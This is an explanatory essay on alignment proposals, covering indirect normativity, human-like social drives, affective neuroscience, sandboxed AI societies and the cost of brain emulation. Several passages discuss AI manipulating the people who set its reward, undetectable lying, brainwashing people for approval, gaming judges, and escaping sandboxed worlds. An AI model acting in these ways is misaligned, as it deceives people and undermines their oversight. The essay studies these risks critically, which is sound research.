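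An exact emulation would answer part of this complaint, because a complete copy of the volunteer would get hungry as she does. Someone would still have to choose the copy's surroundings. The choice of person and surroundings would hardly matter if many kinds of people, starting in many kinds of hypothetical room, would all end up with much the same values. The post considers this possibility, comparing the right values to a beacon that every traveller eventually sees, but finds such convergence too uncertain to bet the future on. It also warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. If the inhabitants settle on values that are only close to the right ones, a powerful AI that pursues those values to the limit may produce something very far from what the right values would recommend.

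The post also argues against giving one person's judgement so much authority, and in favour of a version that draws on many people or everyone. Christiano's definition allows this, since the first person can create others and consult them, but she would still decide whom to create.

People disagree about how much moral philosophy the definition assumes. The 2023 post says that the definition assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which presents a rival design, liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter seems closer to the truth, because although the AI maximises a number, the person who sets the number could reward only an AI that keeps its promises, whatever the outcome.

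### An AI that cannot guess the answer

Christiano's argument about torture assumes that the AI can work out what we can work out. A reader challenged this with an example from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that is easy to compute from the file but practically impossible to reverse. If the project gives the AI only a hash of the volunteer's brain data, the definition of U begins with an extra step, a search through all possible files until one has the right hash, and then continues as before.

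With a long enough hash, only the original data will match, so U is the same number. We would still be confident that torture leads to a low U, because we know that the hash came from a person. But an AI that had only the formal definition could not break the hash and would not know that a human was involved. We therefore cannot safely assume that the AI will draw every conclusion about U that we can. The reader admitted that he had no strong argument that the same would happen with the original brain data, but he doubted that a young AI could build a usable model of a person from it.

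Christiano replied that the AI would not have to get everything from the definition. As long as it noticed that humans are good at predicting other humans, it could imitate our reasoning or ask us. The reader asked what the AI would ask, and how we could answer when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

This last reply is weaker now than it was in 2012. A language model trained on human writing can discuss torture in ordinary words without a formal definition. The hash example is still relevant, though, because an AI could know a great deal about people and not realise that the program in its goal describes one of them. Its designers would have to make sure it made this connection, since the formal definition alone does not ensure it.

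### Could the AI steer the people who define its goal?

The inhabitants can reward the AI only if they look at it, and looking at it may be dangerous. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose as if its choice also determined what every accurate simulation of it will do. People on LessWrong call this influence acausal because no signal passes between the agent and the simulation. An AI that reasoned this way might act in ways that would persuade the people simulating it to enter a high number or adopt an easily satisfied definition of success. The reader who raised this problem at first asked Christiano whether it was likely, but after more thought called it a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

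Another participant answered that the researchers should stay in their box and refuse to let the AI in, the reverse of the usual proposal to keep an AI in a box. Their calculation would take no input and would not require looking at the AI. If they simulated the AI too early, they would be making the same mistake as running any other unfriendly AI, so on this view the objection adds no new problem.

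Christiano partly disagreed. He thought that once the inhabitants were powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because that is how they would control it. The discussion ended with a distinction between two kinds of influence. The AI is supposed to affect the final number through its actions, but it must not affect the judgement of the people who decide how to set that number. The inhabitants can wait until they understand the theory well enough to examine the AI safely, but in the design with a single number they must examine it eventually.

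One reader suggested thinking of the arrangement as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about a number in an imaginary one. The people in the imaginary world control that number and care about our world, so they give the AI a high number in return for making our world good. If the bargain held, humanity might get almost the whole universe from an AI that did not care about humanity.

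Other parties could try to bargain too. In the thread *An argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter who doubted Christiano's approach agreed that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. He said nobody yet knew how to describe an AI that is immune to such blackmail. But he thought the weakness affects any AI that uses this style of decision theory, so it doesn't count against Christiano's goal in particular.

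### Harm done before the answer is known

The AI will act for some time before it knows much about U. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so an AI that doesn't yet know what it is supposed to value may start by collecting them. One commenter used the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for an AI whose goal is good but whose first actions might wipe out the people it is meant to serve.

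In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano proposes that an AI should rate each action by how good we would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. He expects an AI to behave sensibly while it is unsure of our verdict. Suppose the AI is considering demolishing a city to build computers there. If it thinks our verdict on demolition has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 1, the expected verdict is 0.1. If it expects a verdict of about 0.7 for leaving the city alone, it will not demolish the city.

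The calculation works because the AI already has a fairly good idea of what people care about. An AI that knew nothing about our verdict would expect the same score from both actions, and might then choose based on how useful extra computers would be. So this difficulty is largely the same as the previous one. Another reader in the 2012 debate was not very worried about the destruction of the world, because an AI clever enough to take it over should also be clever enough to see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. He was more worried that an AI with a realistic amount of computing power would not manage to do anything. Neither point covers an AI that is good at engineering and bad at understanding people, which developers could presumably build.

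Someone also pointed out that any AI with a sufficiently complicated goal might do damage before working the goal out, even if people had designed the goal directly. The commenter who worried about early destruction replied that people who designed a goal directly would at least have some technical understanding of human values when they switched the AI on, which might be enough to prevent the damage.

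### Handing control to a simulated team

In his simpler version of the plan, the project would build an AI with one instruction, to give control of the world to a certain program in the state it would reach after a set number of steps. The program would contain an emulated research team that would spend those steps working out how to build a friendly AI. The designers outside would only have to make an AI that hands over control, and could leave the problem of human values to the team.

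Its author considered this one of three plausible ways to reach a good outcome. The others were to design a friendly AI before emulation arrives, and to ensure that a careful project is dominant when it does. He thought his approach was easier than designing a friendly AI, unless it also required the full theory of friendly AI, which he considered probable. He also acknowledged a frightening defect. Until the simulated team finishes, the AI's goal is to run the team's world, and it has no reason to protect anyone outside that world. It might therefore begin by destroying the rest of humanity, leaving the team to inherit what remained.

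Christiano asked whether anyone could define an AI that yields control, let alone build one. He regarded his own proposal as the default way to attempt it. The main difference between the two approaches is that Christiano's AI can start acting on its best guess about U immediately, while the other must obtain the program's actual result before human values can guide it. Christiano's version therefore seems safer, if its guesses are good.

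### What replaced the brain model

Christiano later distinguished two ideas in the 2012 essay. The first was to put a person in a box and define her as the simplest model that fits her recorded behaviour. He said newer methods had mostly superseded this step, and that the box had never really been necessary. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was to find out what someone values by asking what she would do in favourable circumstances.

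His newer method, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, replaces the brain model with a powerful prediction program, trained on a real person's answers to questions. The person gets a few days for each question. She can do research and consult friends, and can also put any other question to an imaginary adviser, J. The adviser replies with whatever she herself would have answered after a few days with the same help. If R[J] stands for her answers when she has J to consult, then J represents her considered judgement when

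J = R[J]

so that consulting it further changes nothing. To decide who wins a game of chess, for example, she could ask J about the position after each possible next move, and J would have reached those answers in the same way.

In practice, the program predicts her answer 99% of the time and asks her to work it out the other 1%, which keeps its training up to date. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* gives a compact version of the idea, in which a person consults a perfect imitation of herself, who can consult another, and so on without end. Each copy works for only a short time, so none has to stay sane for centuries. In later discussions, Christiano's critics objected that this works only if hard questions can be broken into short tasks, and that a large bureaucracy whose members each think briefly may never match one person who has thought for a long time.

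Some earlier objections also apply here. A four-year-old with such an adviser would still have foolish opinions about economics, so adults may also fall below the level of ability the method needs. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano also describes an answer that works like a virus, because anyone who reads it gives the same answer to the next question. Such an answer would satisfy the equation perfectly. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely and hopes that intense scrutiny at every step would catch milder ones, provided it removes errors faster than it adds them.

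## Is it enough to reverse engineer human motives?

Researchers might give an AI human motives by reverse engineering the brain mechanisms that produce them, without scanning anyone's brain or asking what an imaginary person would decide. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has spent years on the most detailed version of this idea. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that sufficiently human-like AGIs can probably do things that lead to a good future if people can, and that if people can't, the future will go badly whatever we build.

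It is hard to know how closely a reconstruction must resemble the human brain to be safe. Unlike an emulation, it would contain only the parts that researchers had identified and chosen to include. As with any direct design, its makers would have to show that its motives still work in a mind much cleverer than a person's, in situations no person has faced.

### The learner and the steering

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's life, rather like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate reactions. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that some of these reactions contribute to our social behaviour and moral intuitions, and that safety researchers should reverse engineer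 them.

The future AI Byrnes has in mind would learn by reinforcement, so its code would include a reward function, the formula that scores how well things are going. Innate drives such as hunger play that role in people. Programmers could choose any reward function they like, and Byrnes thinks their choice matters more than anything else they could do to make such an AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, the AI would pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether even its own programmers lived or died.

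This division makes the project look manageable, because researchers would have to recover only the steering circuits, which come from the genes, and not what each person learns over a lifetime. *Two paths forward*, another of Byrnes's posts, says that raising an AGI in a loving human family would not be enough, and the division suggests why. Affection can teach a child to be kind partly because the child already finds affection rewarding. A learner with a different reward function might learn very different things from the same upbringing.

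The genes can't simply contain an instruction to enjoy a friend's happiness. The learning subsystem forms its own concepts, so the thought "my friend is happy" initially reaches the steering circuits as one unlabelled pattern of activity among many. Byrnes tentatively suggests that our own feelings supply the labels. A person learns to recognise her own pleasure, briefly simulates someone else's, and the steering circuit reacts to the simulated feeling. He calls this a sketch, and nobody has yet confirmed that the circuit exists.

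### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks that mechanisms of this kind produce four social drives:

| | The other person feels something | The other person feels something about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they like or admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

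He would leave the enemy drives out by fixing the AI's settings so that everyone counts as a friend. The AI could still oppose a bully, out of sympathy for the victims. However, if we understand other people's emotions by briefly simulating them, an AI with no spite might misread spiteful people, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Sympathy by itself would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, much like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. He argues that in people it develops into pride, a self-image and respect for what others want, so someone can refuse to do something because she isn't the sort of person who does it.

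The two drives would have to be in balance. Byrnes points out that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should have an effect without taking over. He admits that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting. The range might also move, because a desire for everyone's bliss that is harmless in an AI that can't act on it could dominate once the AI can.

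Developers would also have to control whom the AI sympathises with. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch, which reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria. People differ about cases in between, such as flies and bees, and may change their minds after reading a blog post. They also learn to stop empathising when it hurts. An AI with a similar mechanism might come to treat humans as we treat bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

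### Honesty when nobody can catch you

Byrnes says he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people, and that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. An AI far cleverer than everyone around it could devise lies that nobody would detect. If human honesty depends on imagining getting caught, the AI would stop being honest just as it became powerful. A desire for admiration might be even worse, since a superintelligence could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains to make them adore it more.

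Byrnes argues both sides of this question at length. One reason for hope is that people sometimes behave well because of how a cartoon character would see them, and nobody tries to brainwash a fictional character. He also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, yet happily disagrees with people in public when he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his pride in being honest and correct.

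However, people do start to think and behave badly when they live without social contact or hold unchecked power, so pride may need occasional reinforcement from people who can punish. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew as someone who held a lot of power for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble, though his power was never absolute. Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. He relies on introspection and one statesman, which is weak evidence for a claim about superintelligence. An emulated person with great power would raise the same worry, but developers who build an AI's motives could at least try to find and adjust whatever makes power corrupting.

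Motives could also fail gradually. An AI that wanted people to be happy and also wanted to follow social norms might slowly shift the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. Arguing the hopeful case, Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight would see where its behaviour was leading and object. That works only if the AI takes pride in its long-term effect on society as well as in how it treats people today.

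Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how long developers should keep correcting an AI's gut reactions. If they keep supplying labelled examples of honest and dishonest conduct, new technology will eventually produce cases where the labels no longer match what the developers meant, and the AI will follow the labels. If they stop, the AI will keep learning, and its old reactions will attach to ideas whose meaning has changed. For example, if it learned to dislike lying in ordinary conversation and people later began to share memories directly, it might not react to a memory with one detail missing. Byrnes is inclined to keep correcting, partly because human societies already live with the same problem.

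If developers could limit what an AI is able to do, they might not need to give it motives that would stay safe if it had absolute power. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, aims for enough control over AIs' motives and options to let people use the AIs' labour. Byrnes doubts that developers could limit AIs in this way for long. He expects brain-like AGI to be close to radical superintelligence when it first appears, with other groups at most a year or two behind.

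### An AI that enjoys being right

Byrnes's favourite plan is an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything, work out how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence, and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. This is close to the plan for emulated researchers, except that the AI would have a reconstructed human temperament instead of being a copy of a real person.

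The obvious way to produce the temperament is to make the AI want the approval of someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes calls Hugh, but this would likely produce an AI that wants status and will lie to get it. Hugh may approve of the AI when it isn't being honest, so the only thing certain to be present each time is his approval. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it directly affects how Hugh reacts.

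Byrnes prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves the taste of wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and wanting their approval then makes him proud of being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and delighted in understanding might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in being one. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed this way, but he is unsure of the mechanism. He calls the scheme crazy and convoluted, and half hopes that someone will find a simpler principle behind it.

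Building any of this requires the AI's code to recognise human emotions among the concepts the AI has learned. Byrnes leans towards having the AI watch many videos of people, then having programmers search its network for the concepts that correspond to feelings and label them. Videos could support sympathy, but approval would need live conversation in which people ask for help and react to the result. Ordinary image recognition could determine whose approval counts. He would also like a detailed model of how human emotions work, which nobody has. He thinks a complete human connectome and an enormous amount of interpretation might supply one, but that work would be a large part of what an emulation needs.

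In the scenario Byrnes is planning for, someone has built a ruthless brain-like AGI before anyone has reverse engineered human motives or developed emulation. Some of his colleagues suggest telling the AGI to invent emulation, but he thinks it would then have to design something like injectable nanobots that scan trillions of synapses, within a couple of years at best. An honest adviser could still recommend emulation if it turned out to be practical. Byrnes says he hates his own plan and expects it to fail, perhaps because people ignore the advice, but he likes the alternatives even less.

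### Values that people share with other mammals

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay approach human motives through affective neuroscience, which looks for emotions that all mammals share and for the brain systems behind them. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest one way to divide human values into three layers:

- reward systems common to all mammals, namely play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care;
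- specifically human elaborations of these, such as family membership, storytelling and gift giving;
- what people have added by thinking about their values over several thousand years of culture.

An AI that began with this outline would have less to learn from watching people. Suppose there are a million equally plausible theories of what people value, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. The AI would need about 20 observations to find the right theory. If neuroscience had already reduced the million to a thousand, the AI would need about 10, so it would have fewer chances to do harm while it was still learning.

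The saving is real only if the neuroscience is correct. If it wrongly excluded the true theory, no number of observations would correct the error. Sarma and colleagues regard unreliable findings in biology and psychology as a key obstacle, and say the most immediate next step is to replicate the studies the approach would depend on.

They also propose simulating whole simple animals in virtual bodies, starting with a worm that has 302 neurons and moving up to the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Researchers could then run AI safety tests in the animals' virtual worlds. For instance, they could test whether some species are more prone to addiction, which resembles an AI exploiting its own reward signal, and whether an added module would protect them.

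Someone can know what people value without caring about it. A con artist, for example, may understand grief and family loyalty very well. Most of the benefit that Sarma and colleagues describe comes from helping an AI learn our values, while Byrnes is trying to find out what would make an AI want to act on them. Someone would also have to choose which systems from the mammalian list to give the AI, since the list includes rage.

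### Learning from brain recordings

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews a wider set of methods and calls many of them embryonic. It uses a framework from the AI company DeepMind that divides technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people meant) and assurance (letting people check that a system works as intended).

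One proposal is to train AI systems on recordings of human brains. In a simple version, a network learns its usual task while also paying a penalty whenever its internal responses differ from those of people who saw or heard the same thing:

total error = task error + *λ* × mismatch with the brain

The number *λ* sets how much the match matters. If it is zero, the brain data has no effect, and if it is very large, the network may get worse at its task. Mineault and colleagues hope this kind of training would help AI systems learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar ones. If a network groups situations as people do, it is more likely to extend an instruction to new cases as people would. But a kidnapper and a rescuer may both see that a child is frightened, so a shared way of seeing things doesn't determine motive.

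Inferring the brain's own reward functions gets closer to motive. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining several methods, including comparisons across species and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. But several rewards can explain the same behaviour. A woman who returns a lost wallet may value honesty or may fear that a camera has seen her. These motives would lead her to act differently only when she is sure that nobody is watching, which is also when it matters most which of them an AI has inherited. Brain recordings might help to separate the two motives, since they presumably look different in the brain even when they lead to the same act.

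A third method is the embodied digital twin, a model that learns to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour moment by moment and then controls a virtual body. Mineault and colleagues class it as a simulation. A good twin could predict what an animal would do without revealing why.

They would copy selected human strengths, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, rather than human nature as a whole. Their review points out that people wage war and favour their own group, and that even choosing Gandhi as a template would raise hard questions about identity and values. Copying only the strengths avoids putting every human vice into a machine, but it assumes that the strengths work without the rest. Human cooperation may depend partly on anger at cheats, so removing that anger as a flaw might also remove the cooperation.

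### Imitation as a rough form of uploading

The forum essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that only individuals have values, and that there are no "human values" for researchers to recover. A person's values may be about as complicated as their mind. On this view, building a smarter agent that is loyal to you is very hard unless the agent contains an emulation of you, explicitly or not. If nobody can scan your brain, a program could gradually learn to imitate you, and would amount to an unfinished upload that is still improving.

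The author thinks most emulations would care at least a little about their originals. Commenters doubted that this would last. One thought his own values had changed over the past ten years, and expected a faster copy to diverge sooner. The author replied that people usually approve of the ways in which they have changed. This is less reassuring for the original than for the copy, because the original might not have approved of the changes in advance.

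The technical problem is that predicting a person can be harder than being one. Suppose someone chooses between two words ten times in a row, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. A working model of that person could produce one sequence in a single run, but a program that relied on the model might need thousands of runs to estimate how likely a particular sequence was. A system trained to predict people has to estimate these probabilities, so it may become cleverer than the person it predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such a system to an alien actress, who can play a human part perfectly without being anything like the character.

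The essay's remedy is to give the program recordings from the person's brain while it learns. If the recordings make her next action almost certain, a single run of a good model will predict it, and a program that plays her like an actress has no advantage over one that simply simulates her. But the program could then just read off a decision she has already made. To prevent this, the trainers would give it older and older recordings, so that it has to work out more of her thinking. They would also start from an untrained network, because a large existing model might already be smarter than she is.

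This proposal is ingenious, but it has no results yet. The biggest obstacle, according to the proposal, is keeping the program from having to model the rest of the world. If the person is talking to a friend, the program must predict the friend as well, and may learn much more than one human mind. The training would therefore need a very carefully constructed environment.

Even perfect prediction in that environment might produce only a simulation of her, which could behave quite differently on a problem she had never faced. The author agrees that this is the main bottleneck but thinks that ordinary progress in machine learning can deal with it. A commenter was much less hopeful, pointing out that behaviour in unfamiliar conditions has been a notorious problem for the field. (Machine learning used to fill gaps in a scanned brain raises the same doubt on a smaller scale.)

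### Raising AIs in sealed worlds

Jacob Cannell proposes testing motives before anyone depends on them. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he suggested raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would believe they were human. They wouldn't try to escape, because they would have no reason to think there was anywhere else to go. Their operators could listen to their thoughts and pause or rewind time. The designers might also change the world's science so that building an AI seemed very difficult, which would make the inhabitants less likely to suspect they were AIs.

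Readers criticised the scheme. One compared it to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant and manipulative adult. Another objected to confining an entire civilisation for economic gain, and Cannell admitted that he had not considered the ethics. He answered the first complaint by arguing that a prisoner who doesn't know about the guards can't try to persuade them. But that holds only while the world has no visible flaws, and the scheme would have its cleverest inhabitants doing scientific research, which might reveal them.

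More than ten years later, Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed using the sealed world to compare designs. Small societies of AIs would grow up, cooperate and compete, while panels of human judges scored how well each AI served the others' interests. In the final test of the most promising designs, one agent would gain magical powers and could either revive and empower everyone else by giving up its own life, or rule forever to their detriment. The operators could also take the losers out of several such worlds, let them look around each world, and ask which they would prefer to live in.

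Such an experiment would at least try to observe how an agent behaves once nobody can punish it, which Byrnes can only argue about. Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about what gives an AI its character. Cannell thinks that intelligent systems tend to have much the same basic objectives and that brain-like designs converge, so most of the difference comes from the data an AI grows up with. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from the reward function. Researchers could in principle settle this by raising AIs with different reward functions in the same society inside a sealed world.

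Cannell says that the agents couldn't learn to please the judges, because information would flow only out of the simulation. This is true of a single agent during its life, but the designers would keep only the designs that scored well. After enough rounds, they might have selected for whatever impresses judges, including noble behavior that appears only in dramatic final choices.

The sample of agents might also be unrepresentative. Cannell estimated that a cluster of a thousand graphics chips could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills. Such agents would be near-copies of one mind, and how they treat each other is a poor guide to how any of them would treat a stranger.

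Finally, someone would have to release the successful design from its sealed world, where it would have known nothing of computers, its makers or their tests. Today's language models learn from text that discusses all of these, so a project would have to train its AIs from scratch on censored material and then tell the truth to any it wanted to use. An agent that had given up its life for its neighbours would learn that they were part of an experiment run by the people now asking for its help. Tests inside the sealed world could not show how it would react to this.

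## What has to be measured and built to emulate a human brain?

To run trusted people as software, a project would need a map of each person's brain and a functional model, which is a set of equations that describe how neurons respond to input and how they change. It would need the equations to simulate brain activity and the map to make the simulation specific to one person. So far, researchers have imaged less than a millionth of a human brain in enough detail to see its synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. Their functional models mostly leave out learning.

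### One brain and one attempt

Every method that can show a whole region's synapses works on dead tissue. In animal studies, laboratories flush the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place as the animal dies, then remove the brain, cut it up and image the pieces (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). A volunteer for emulation would die during the chemical flush, and the project would have only that one brain to work with.

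If researchers later realised that they had overlooked an important protein, they could check for it only in tissue they had kept. Some electron microscopes burn away a layer 5 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick after each picture, and others shave off a slice and discard it. Another technique collects the slices on tape or a silicon wafer, so that researchers can stain and photograph them again. It is slower to set up but much better suited to an irreplaceable brain.

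The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope can't separate things closer together than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes can resolve these fibres, which is why they have produced nearly all the existing maps. A newer method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue itself. Researchers embed a slice in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in all directions. At a sixteenfold expansion, a 50-nanometre fibre becomes 800 nanometres wide, which is wide enough for a light microscope to follow.

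A cubic millimetre of brain then becomes a cube 16 millimetres on each side, with 4,096 times its original volume. A whole human brain, at about 1.2 litres, would expand to almost five cubic metres of gel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has tried expansion at anything close to this scale, and uneven swelling remains an unsolved problem. Larger brains are also harder to cut cleanly into millimetre-thick slabs. Each cut severs many fibres, which software must later rejoin.

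### How many microscopes?

The best published test of expansion microscopy for mapping every neuron in a sample is a method called LICONN. Its developers imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, using a fairly standard microscope. There are 8,766 hours in a year, so a microscope that never stopped would cover

0.001 × 8,766 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.3 cubic millimetres a year

At this rate, a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist. LICONN recorded about 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, whereas a system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million, which is about 56 times as many. If someone could combine the two, the requirement would fall to

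900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

That could mean running 16,000 microscopes for a year, or 4,000 for four years. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and data storage.

This estimate is encouraging, but it depends on a machine that doesn't exist. ExA-SPIM, the fast system, distinguishes details about 250 nanometres apart, compared with about 20 for LICONN. Its designers are working on a new lens that should reduce this to between 50 and 150. The estimate also assumes that the fast system could maintain its speed all year. The fastest electron microscopes can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million when sample changes and repairs are included. If expansion systems slowed down even tenfold for similar reasons, the project would need 160,000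 of them.

| Method | Cubic millimetres per machine-year | Machine-years for a human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 6 | 190,000 | Calculation for a mouse brain |
| Expansion, standard microscope | 1.3 | 900,000 | One sample of 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Expansion, fast optics | 75 | 16,000 | A combination nobody has built |

The electron microscope figure comes from a calculation that twenty machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Nobody has done such a scan; the largest piece of mouse brain with a dense map is one cubic millimetre, and current projects aim for ten. Elsewhere in the same report, Zanichelli and colleagues say scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 machines, which is about three times as much work and would raise the human figure to around half a million machine-years. They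 also cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade, which falls between the two. These machines cost $500,000 to $10 million each, so even the lowest figure implies tens of billions of dollars for equipment.

X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue. A group of research centres in Asia and the Pacific plans to X-ray an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which would show cells and long fibres but not synapses.

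Imaging a human brain at ten nanometres per voxel would also produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data to store, or more than two billion terabytes. Software can already compress electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 million terabytes. Storing that much data would be expensive, but storage looks like a smaller obstacle than the microscopes.

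### Following each neuron

Software then has to follow every neuron from image to image. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, and some human fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. One mistake can cut a neuron in two or join it to a neighbour, so people have to check the result.

In the largest human sample so far, about a cubic millimetre that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient, software found some 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release contained 104 corrected cells. At that pace, checking all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. The true figure would probably be higher, because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and most long fibres must have run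 out of it. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that one complete mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

For this reason, checking used to make up most of the estimated cost. Schons writes that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, projected that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking.

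In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of neurons that people had verified. It judges whether a proposed join is plausible for a real neuron, and it reduces human checking about eightyfold. That might be enough for a mouse brain, but a human brain would still need nearly four billion hours of checking, so the checking would have to become almost completely automatic. Schons thinks this will happen within a few years, and says many experts agree.

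Another solution is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, uses viruses to give each neuron its own random combination of 18 marker proteins. If a fibre disappears into a damaged slice, software can look for the same combination on the other side. In a piece of mouse brain, these proteins made automatic tracing about eight times more accurate than using a single colour.

With 25 markers there would be 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations, so more than two thousand neurons in a human brain would share each one. These duplicates are a limited problem because neurons with the same combination will usually be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would share both a combination and a connection. Getting the markers into the cells is harder. The viruses must infect neurons while the brain is alive, so a volunteer would have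 to undergo gene therapy throughout her brain before she died. The best virus that doctors could inject into a vein reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

### What the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram would omit most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers can see a synapse and its size in an electron microscope image, but not which receptor proteins it contains. Those proteins help determine how strongly the synapse acts and how long its effect lasts.

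Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, a connectome is not enough to reliably predict where signals go. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986. Another team later activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs in the worm's head. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the connectome. Much of the difference came from chemicals that travel between neurons outside the synapses. The worm makes over 300 small signalling proteins of this sort, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

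Expansion microscopy has an advantage here because researchers can stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins. One team has imaged more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain by washing out each set of stains before adding the next. But each round of staining requires another round of imaging. If a microscope could distinguish four proteins at a time, imaging twenty would take five rounds and increase the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000. LICONN's developers have found a possible shortcut by training software to predict the locations of some proteins from the shape of the tissue alone.

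Nobody knows how many proteins an emulation would need. Schons mentions that it could be hundreds. Some other details may not matter much, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still behave like worms. Researchers would want to know which differences are harmless before destroying anyone's brain to emulate it.

### From a map to moving signals

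Software can now turn the map into equations. A simple model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with electrical charge and fires when it is full enough:

*τ* × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* × *I*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is the voltage it returns to when nothing happens, *I* is the current coming in, *R* is the cell's resistance, and *τ* says how quickly the cell settles. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops back. The incoming current is the sum of the signals from all the neurons that connect to it, each multiplied by the strength *w* of the connection:

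*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

The connectome shows which neurons belong in this sum. The size of a synapse roughly indicates *w*, and molecular markers help show whether the connection excites or inhibits. More elaborate models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. Researchers don't yet know how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

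The remaining numbers have to come from recording living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of such data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has recorded all the neurons of any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, for minutes at a time. In mice, researchers can record up to a million of some 70 million neurons, but only twice a second, too slow to detect individual spikes. In people, a probe inserted during surgery records about a hundred neurons for 10 to 20 minutes.

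Recording more neural activity might not be enough to determine a brain model's parameters, because many different combinations of them can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, for example, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. An experimenter can find out by switching one on and seeing what the other does. Researchers do this in animals by altering the neurons' genes so that light switches them on, but they can't do so in people.

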